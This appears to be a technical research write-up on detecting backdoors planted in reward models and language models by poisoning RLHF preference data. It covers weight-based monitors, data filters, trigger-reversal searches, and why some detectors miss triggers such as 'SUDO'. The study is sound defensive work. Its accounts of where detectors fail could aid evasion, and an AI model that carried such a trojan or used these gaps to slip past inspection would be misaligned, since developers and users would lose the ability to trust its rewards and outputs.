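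Without a base model, the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat fell to zero, although a much smaller public model with 1.1 billion parameters worked as a substitute when ReMiss had ten attempts. Implicit reward also reflects the reward model only indirectly. If a trojan in the reward model fails to carry over to the language model, as happened in Rando and Tramèr's experiments when they poisoned less than 5% of the pairs, chosen at random, ReGap cannot detect it.

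### Other tests on the same five models

The Llama 2 model in TrojAI's attention study was the first of the competition models. The testers supplied the trigger themselves, so the study was not a search.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried to find out what was wrong with models 3 and 5 by comparing them with Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B. It did not recover the triggers. But the kinds of prompt on which the models differed most included requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft, which pointed to the right area. The paper takes this as a sign of deliberate tampering. That may be too strong, since two models with different safety training would differ on such requests anyway, as the paper acknowledges. (The paper also says that the models were trained with DPO, whereas the organizers say they used RLHF.)

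The best results came from a method that detects a trigger when it appears in a prompt. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and find the directions in which the difference has the greatest effect. They take 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, which makes 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. Their monitor records the highest and lowest activations along each direction as the model processes ordinary prompts, and flags any prompt whose activations fall outside the range seen so far.

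False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more prompts. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the last has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this guarantees a rate below 1% after about 256,000 prompts, though the actual rate can fall below 1% much sooner.

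On model 1 the monitor flagged 98.7% of prompts with the trigger, and on the other four it flagged all of them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary prompts. BEAT, a detector that doesn't use the weights, caught between 0.3% and 32% of prompts with the trigger at a similar false-alarm rate. This is good evidence that RLHF poisoning leaves a strong trace in the weights, at least when a quarter of the data is poisoned. The monitor also needed neither the trigger nor any siblings. But it can't show that a model is free of trojans before use because, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out, their method can't reveal a trojan during an audit if none of the audit's prompts contains the trigger.

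### Checking the preference data

All these searches examined the trained language models, not the reward models used to train them. A developer who has the preference data can also search it for poisoned examples before training either model.

One simple filter removes the pairs with the highest training loss, on the theory that false labels are hard to fit. *RLHFPoison* removed the top 5%. This weakened the attack, which was meant to make answers longer, but also made the language model's answers more harmful. The filter had evidently removed pairs that trained the model to be safe.

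The filter should do even worse against a trigger such as "SUDO", because a reward model that has learned the trojan fits the poisoned pairs well. If it scores the harmful answer 2 points higher when the trigger is present, the loss on a poisoned pair is only 0.13. Any honest pair that it misranks has a loss above 0.69, so the filter would remove those pairs before the poisoned ones. Even clean reward models misrank about a quarter of honest pairs.

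Filters based on reward scores did badly against the attack on image generators in *The Alignment Illusion*. The best one caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs at a cut-off that also removed 5% of the clean pairs. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 300 poisoned, it would remove about 26 poisoned pairs and 485 clean ones. *DPOison-VL*, whose attack alters images and leaves the labels correct, tested filters that compare images by their features. Those filters also had trouble separating poisoned examples from clean ones. Changing the images before training sometimes forced the attacker to poison more data, but did not reliably stop the attack.

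*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the damage from false labels without identifying them. One version of its method removes the K pairs that could affect DPO training most, and another keeps them but gives them less weight. Both versions make sense against an attacker who picks the most influential pairs, but they would probably help less against one who poisons pairs at random. The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false.

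Developers can also avoid outside preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training with automatic, rule-based rewards leaves no preference labels to corrupt. Attackers can still poison such training in other ways, and qualities such as tact or harmlessness are hard to score with rules.

### Tests on reward models themselves

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports the most direct test on a poisoned reward model. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features recognized pairs containing the trigger "SUDO" with a ROC-AUC of 0.98. Two other findings make this result more convincing. A linear probe on the raw activations reached only 0.59, and suppressing the 200 features most associated with the trigger restored 95% of the reversed preferences, while suppressing 200 random features restored 14%.

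The researchers also checked whether their classifiers worked on changes absent from the training data. Using an unpoisoned reward model, they trained one classifier to recognize misleading phrases added to answers. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on new phrases. A classifier trained on answers reworded by one language model scored 0.90 on answers reworded by another. They did not try the equivalent test for trojans, training on one trigger and testing on another.

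The paper's results on unpoisoned reward models show how difficult a blind search could be. The researchers took pairs of answers that each model had ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking, either by having GPT-4o reword both answers without changing their meaning or by adding a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one. The table gives the share of rankings they reversed.

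| Reward model | Anthropic data, reworded | Anthropic data, phrases added | TruthfulQA, reworded | TruthfulQA, phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 41% | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Skywork, 4B | 38% | 33% | 64% | 72% |
| Beaver, 7B | 53% | 76% | 60% | 99% |
| Poisoned model, 7B | 31% | 27% | 28% | 24% |

The poisoned model was the hardest of the four to mislead in these ways, though "SUDO" reversed more than 92% of its correct rankings on both datasets. An inspector who judged reward models by how easily their rankings could be reversed would have suspected the wrong models. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other models, because the researchers tried up to five pairs of phrases on each example, and Beaver had ranked only 14% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly to begin with. The phrases also differed between the two answers, whereas "SUDO" was in the prompt both answers shared.

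None of this tests whether a detector can pick out a poisoned reward model from a group of clean ones. Researchers could make a small start with models that are already released. The competition's clean reward model and the 7B reward models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned were all built from Llama 2 7B and trained on much the same data, so researchers could compare their embeddings to see whether the tokens of "SUDO" stand out. They could then repeat the comparison with less heavily poisoned models. This would show whether the winning teams' idea also works on reward models, but the test would not be blind, because the triggers are public.

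For a blind test, someone would have to train new reward models with secret triggers, along with enough clean ones to measure false alarms.

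## Which methods still apply when the output is a score

A detector can work on a reward model only if the evidence it looks for exists there. TrojAI ran its detectors on networks that choose a class, an action or the next word. A reward model outputs a single number with an arbitrary zero point. TrojAI never ran its detectors on reward models, so the conclusions here are mostly inferred from how each method works.

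### Why a detector must compare two answers

Suppose a trigger adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt. Write c(x) for an amount that depends only on the prompt x, including any trigger in it. If the new score is r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), the gap between answers A and B is

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so a trigger that adds the same amount, c(x), to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the loss nor the ranking. In fully successful RLHF, it multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), so the language model's probabilities don't change.

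The loss never penalizes c(x), so training leaves it largely to chance. Two clean reward models can rank every pair the same way even though their scores for some prompts differ by several points. A detector that looks for large changes in the average score may therefore flag a harmless phrase and miss a trojan that leaves the average unchanged. In this invented example, the prompt asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar. Answer A warns of toxic gas, and answer B says the mixture is safe.

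| Added to the prompt | A | B | Average | Gap, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "thanks in advance" | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| "linen" (the trigger) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

A detector that measures changes in the average score would flag the polite phrase and miss the trojan. If A and B are equally likely before training and β = 1, the language model learns to give the dangerous answer 5% of the time in the first two cases and 73% of the time in the third.

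Rando and Tramèr avoided this problem when they measured their trojans. They plotted each pair's gap with the trigger against its gap without it. The two gaps had a strong positive correlation in clean models, and the correlation turned negative as the researchers poisoned more of the data. An inspector who suspects that a phrase is a trigger could compute the same correlation, and c(x) would not affect it.

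Equal lifts do matter to a developer who compares scores with a fixed cut-off. If a filter keeps every training example that scores above 2.5, the polite phrase in the table raises the dangerous answer's score enough for the filter to keep it. The developer can avoid this by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

### Weight classifiers

Methods that use only the weights should in principle work on reward models, because they don't depend on the form of the output. They work better when the base model is known, as in TrojAI, but reward training may not have started directly from that model. For example, Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversations before adding the layer that outputs the score (the score head). If an inspector subtracts the public Llama 2 weights from such a model, the difference contains the effects of both the conversation fine-tuning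 and the reward training.

The score head can also make reward models harder to compare, because it has no counterpart in the base model and usually starts from random numbers. Those numbers determine which direction in the final activations counts as "better", and training pushes the earlier layers to use that direction. Two reward models with different starting heads may therefore learn the same preferences through different weight changes, which a classifier that compares weights position by position would have trouble matching. An inspector who trains comparison models could reduce this problem by starting each one with the suspect model's own head.

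A reward model also has plenty of spare capacity, which makes trojans hard to see in the weights. A preference label carries at most one bit of information, so 400,000 labels supply at most 400,000 bits to a model with 7 billion weights.

### What the labeled models would cost

The linear classifier generally needs about 50 labeled models of the same architecture. Huster and colleagues competed on the leaderboards of six TrojAI rounds, each of which supplied 120 to 288 training models, or 40 to 119 per architecture. No comparable collection of reward models exists, so the inspector would have to train such a collection.

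By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Suppose the inspector uses 400,000 preference pairs, as many as went into the reward model in *Probing Preference Representations*, and each prompt and answer together take 1,000 tokens. With two answers per pair, that makes 800 million tokens, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 6 × 7 billion × 800 million, or about 3.4 × 10^19 operations. A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take 23 hours. The table assumes a rental price of $3 an hour and also shows a smaller dataset, the size of the one that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, with an assumed 300 tokens per prompt and answer.

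| Preference data | One model | 50 models | 288 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 pairs, short answers | 0.7 GPU-hours, $2 | 37 GPU-hours, $110 | 214 GPU-hours, $640 |
| 400,000 pairs, long answers | 23 GPU-hours, $70 | 1,170 GPU-hours, $3,500 | 6,720 GPU-hours, $20,000 |

Real costs would be several times higher than the table's figures, because software rarely runs this efficiently and some runs fail. For example, Reese and colleagues report that some of the 209 language models TrojAI's testers trained for the April 2024 round failed its entry requirements. Even at ten times those figures, 50 reward models would cost at most about $35,000, which many companies could afford.

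The harder problem is making the models used to train the classifier resemble a suspect model whose trigger, preference data and training settings may all be unknown. In TrojAI's August 2024 malware round, the better detectors classified about 61% of models correctly when the learning rate was below 0.001 and 50% when it was higher. A classifier trained on the wrong kind of reward model could do equally badly, as the linear classifier did in round 13.

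Two other weight methods need no poisoned examples. Khilar's test looks for tokens that trigger unusually strong responses in a fine-tuned model. It uses only the early layers, so the score head doesn't affect it, but it would need a few clean reward models built on the same base. The distillation test would train several students to imitate the suspect model's score gaps, then compare the size of their weights with the suspect's. Based on the figures above, training five students on the larger dataset would take about 117 GPU-hours. Both methods seem better suited than the linear classifier to testing a single suspect reward model, though neither has a track record on models of this size.

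### Tests that lose their signal

The row-sum test can't be applied to a reward model that outputs a single score, because the test compares rows of the final layer and a score head has only one row.

Some reward models output several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for length, but the test's theory wouldn't apply to them either. It assumes that the rows represent competing classes, so that the attacker's class must beat the others whenever the trigger is present, but separate scores don't compete. Reese and colleagues also note that the theory requires final features that can't be negative, and those of Llama models can be.

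BAIT fails because it uses next-word probabilities, which a reward model doesn't produce. An inspector could reattach the base model's output layer, but the pairwise loss never trained the network to predict the attacker's text. SRI's memorization score, which measures how much the beginning of a text raises the probability of its end, fails for the same reason.

A scanner like Microsoft's might still work on a reward model in one case. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned conversations in the fine-tuning that came before the reward model, mainly for simplicity, so the model learned to predict that text, including the trigger. If traces survive the later training, a reward model with its output layer restored might still leak the trigger, and the scanner could look for it. BAIT probably still wouldn't work, because the harmful answers all differ. An attacker could also easily remove this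 clue, because the trojan works even when the earlier fine-tuning data is clean.

### Searching for a reversal

Trigger inversion does carry over, but with a new objective. The inspector collects prompts that each have a known good answer and a known bad one, then looks for a short text t that maximizes

G(t) = average over pairs of [ r(x + t, bad answer) − r(x + t, good answer) ]

where x + t is the prompt with the text added. Any equal lift cancels within each pair. The average has a weakness, however, because one extreme pair can dominate it. This example shows the gap, bad minus good, in three pairs.

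| Added text | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average gap | Rankings reversed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 12 | −2 | −2 | 2.7 | 1 of 3 | 1.42 |
| "linen" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 0.31 |

"River" has the best G(t), but only "linen" reverses every ranking. Minimizing −log sigmoid(gap), averaged over the pairs, is safer, and the last column shows the resulting losses. This is the reward model's own training loss with the labels reversed, so the search looks for text that makes the model's rankings match labels like the attacker's.

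PICCOLO and DBS search through blends of words, so they need an output, such as a reward model's score, that changes smoothly as the blend changes. A reward model that compares two answers acts much like a two-way classifier, so TrojAI's sentiment rounds are the nearest precedent for this search. Searching a reward model may take less computation, because the inspector needs one search for reversed preferences instead of one for every label.

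The pairs don't have to cover the subject that the attacker poisoned. In one experiment, Rando and Tramèr poisoned 3% of the data, choosing only conversations about murder. When they added the trigger to test prompts on every subject, the 7B reward model's accuracy fell to 30.2%, compared with 38.2% when they had poisoned random conversations. A search using ordinary safety questions could therefore have found that trigger too.

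### Why the search also finds natural triggers

The same search will also find text that nobody planted. Some of that text should reverse the ranking, because a reward model is supposed to let the prompt change which answer is better. If the prompt about bleach ends with "give me the false answer for my quiz", answer B is the better one, and a good reward model will prefer it. A classifier that sorts traffic signs doesn't have this problem, because no sticker turns a stop sign into a yield sign.

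Text that isn't a trojan trigger can also reverse rankings by exploiting shortcuts in the reward model. If the bad answers in the sample happen to be longer, the phrase "explain in great detail" could reverse many rankings even in a model with no trojan. The inspector can reduce this risk by choosing pairs of answers with similar length and format. Optimization can also find nonsense strings that make a clean model misrank answers.

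Comparing the suspect with clean reward models would help with all of these. The inspector could run the same search on several clean models to check whether the suspect reaches a much lower loss, and could also try the suspect's string on them. An instruction such as the one about the quiz should reverse the clean models' rankings too, but a planted trigger should not, because they never trained on it. This test can't distinguish a trojan from a nonsense string that happens to fool only the suspect, so the inspector still needs to know how easily the search finds such strings in clean models.

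The size of the reversal may provide another clue. Reese and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with Purdue's scanner for object detectors. Patches that nobody planted could succeed more than half the time, while the search often recovered weakened versions of planted triggers that succeeded only 50–70% of the time. Because these success rates overlapped, the scanner also considered how confident the model was in its wrong answers. For a reward model, the equivalent is the size of the reversed gap, which was larger in models with more poisoned data.

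Ex-Ray looks riskier for reward models. It classifies a trigger as natural if the trigger uses the same internal features that ordinarily distinguish two classes. A trigger such as "SUDO" might work by reversing the effect of the features that distinguish harmless answers from harmful ones, in which case Ex-Ray would classify the trojan as natural.

Setting a cut-off for the search normally requires labeled models, but TABDet, a method from SRI's team, suggests a way to use labeled models from other tasks. TABDet adds candidate triggers to the inputs of sentence classifiers, question-answering models and models that find names in text. Their outputs have different shapes, so TABDet reduces each set of outputs to quantiles, such as the lowest value, the median and the highest. One classifier can then learn from all three kinds of model. An inspector could summarize a reward model's score gaps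 in the same way and use a classifier trained on other networks. It is unknown whether the patterns would carry over, and the gaps would at least need rescaling, since the range of scores varies between reward models.

SRI also combined trigger search with weight analysis. Its team calculated how slightly changing each weight would change the model's output on inputs containing candidate triggers, then trained a classifier on those derivatives. The classifier did much better than the team's analysis of the weights alone on an image round and a malware round, but no better than guessing on an object-detection round. For a reward model, the inspector would take the derivatives of the gap between scores rather than of a single score. The classifier would still need labeled reward models to train on, and the search would first have to get close to a real trigger.

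### Probes and sensitivity to inputs

Linear probes can work on a reward model's activations, but they need triggered examples, and an inspector who has those can just compare the score gaps. The score head is a linear probe on the final layer, so a trojan that reverses rankings already shows up in the scores.

SRI's Jacobian method for game-playing agents is the closest precedent in TrojAI because the outputs it differentiates include a single number, the agent's estimate of future reward. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the approach also detected poisoned agents in new environments and with modified architectures. That matters for reward models because an inspector is unlikely to have labeled examples that exactly match the suspect model.

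The prompt-only amount c(x) doesn't depend on the answer, so it doesn't affect the derivative of a score with respect to the words of the answer. It can affect the derivative with respect to the words of the prompt, but the inspector can cancel it by taking the derivative of the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

The rest is harder with text. In the simplest game, each input described a fixed square of a grid, so a classifier could learn what a strange response to that square meant. The twelfth word of a prompt has no fixed meaning, so the inspector would have to group the derivatives by concept, for instance by measuring how strongly the score responds when an answer becomes slightly more harmful.

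It is also unclear whether a reward model's trojan would leave any trace on ordinary inputs. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models were about as accurate as clean ones on prompts without the trigger, even with 10% of the data poisoned. A poisoned model could rank answers equally well while its scores respond less strongly to harm, but nobody seems to have checked. Testing this would be cheap at the prices above, since the inspector needs only ordinary preference pairs and some labeled reward models.

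### When the trigger is a topic or part of the answer

The verdicts so far mostly concern a fixed string in the prompt. Other triggers change them, as the table shows.

| Method | Fixed string in the prompt | Topic of the prompt | Feature of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight classifier | Possible with matched models | Possible if the examples include topic trojans | Possible, but ordinary biases may leave similar traces |
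| Test for unusual tokens | Good fit | May point to words about the topic | Suits a name or phrase, not a style |
| Search for a reversal | Good fit | May find words about the topic | Needs a different objective |
| Jacobian method | Depends on traces without the trigger | Works if the sample covers the topic | Best fit, since ordinary answers contain the feature |
| Row-sum test, BAIT | No signal | No signal | No signal |

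A topic trigger needs no added text, so the attacker only has to change labels. TrojAI had a rough equivalent in one of its games, where lava squares appeared at random. The trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could occur by chance, and Reese and colleagues explain that planting the trojan required changing only the reward. SRI's method did well there too, though lava is a far simpler subject than any conversation topic.

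The most direct test for a topic trojan is to measure accuracy on each topic separately. Suppose a clean reward model agrees with trusted labels 75% of the time, and the inspector has 20 trusted pairs on each of 500 topics. The inspector flags any topic where the model ranks seven or fewer pairs correctly. A clean topic has about a 0.02% chance of being flagged, so the test would produce about 0.1 false alarms across all 500. If a trojan cut accuracy on one topic to 30%, the test would catch it 77% of the time. This takes 10,000 trusted pairs and no access to the weights. Some topics are harder than others, so the inspector would need clean reward models to establish the normal accuracy for each. The attacker's topic might also not be on the list.

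A trigger in the answer can reverse a ranking. For example, if the reward model adds 3 points to any answer that mentions a certain company, an answer that mentions it can outrank one that would otherwise score higher. The inspector can search for such a trigger by maximizing the average of r(x, y + t) − r(x, y), where t is text added to the answer y. The prompt x is the same in both terms, so c(x) cancels again.

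This search will find many natural triggers, which change the score even though nobody planted them. People may prefer answers with a warning, a source or a polite ending, and even clean reward models change many of their rankings when someone adds a few misleading phrases. An unexplained preference for one brand would be more suspicious. The inspector could replace the brand with its competitors in the same answers and see whether the score falls.

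### Reward models that write out their judgments

Some reward models are language models without a score head. They read the prompt and one or more answers, write an assessment, and end with a mark or the name of the better answer. They produce word probabilities, so they allow some of the methods that can't be used when a model outputs only a score.

BAIT could find a trojan that makes the judge write the same unusual sentence each time. It would do badly if the planted output were an ordinary verdict, because its mathematics assumes that the planted output never occurs in clean data, where verdicts are constant. Suppose a clean judge ends every assessment with "A is better" or "B is better". After "B", the remaining words are almost certain for any prompt, so the Q-score would be close to 1 and BAIT would flag the clean judge.

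The row-sum test again has rows to compare, one for each token in the vocabulary. Its theory still fits poorly because the final features can be negative, and because a trojan that favors the worse answer must produce "A" for some pairs and "B" for others.

The inspector can still search for a reversal by comparing the probabilities of the two verdicts. The inspector should test each pair of answers in both orders, because a judge may favor the answer it reads first. If the judge writes an assessment before its verdict, PICCOLO and DBS can't compute the gradients they need, because choosing words breaks the gradient between the prompt and the verdict. Asking for the verdict immediately would restore the gradient, but might miss a trojan that acts through the written reasons.

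If the judge scores answers one at a time, a trigger that raises every score equally becomes dangerous because the scale has a maximum. On a scale of 1 to 10, adding 4 points turns both an 8 and a 6 into 10s, so a good answer no longer outscores a mediocre one.

A judge's written reasons can help an inspector who already suspects a particular trigger. If the judge praises a dangerous answer only when "linen" is in the prompt, its reasons may reveal what the attacker wanted. They may also be plausible but false, so the change in the verdict is better evidence. If developers trained the judge on written assessments, it may reproduce the poisoned ones. Microsoft's scanner, which looks for leaked training text, would then have more text to search than in a reward model with a score head.

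Labeled examples of such judges would cost more. Suppose a 7B judge is trained with reinforcement learning and writes eight 1,000-token assessments for each of the 400,000 pairs. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so the total is about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, more than five times as many as for the model with a score head. At the same speed and price, 50 judges would cost about $19,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because writing text usually runs much less efficiently than training.
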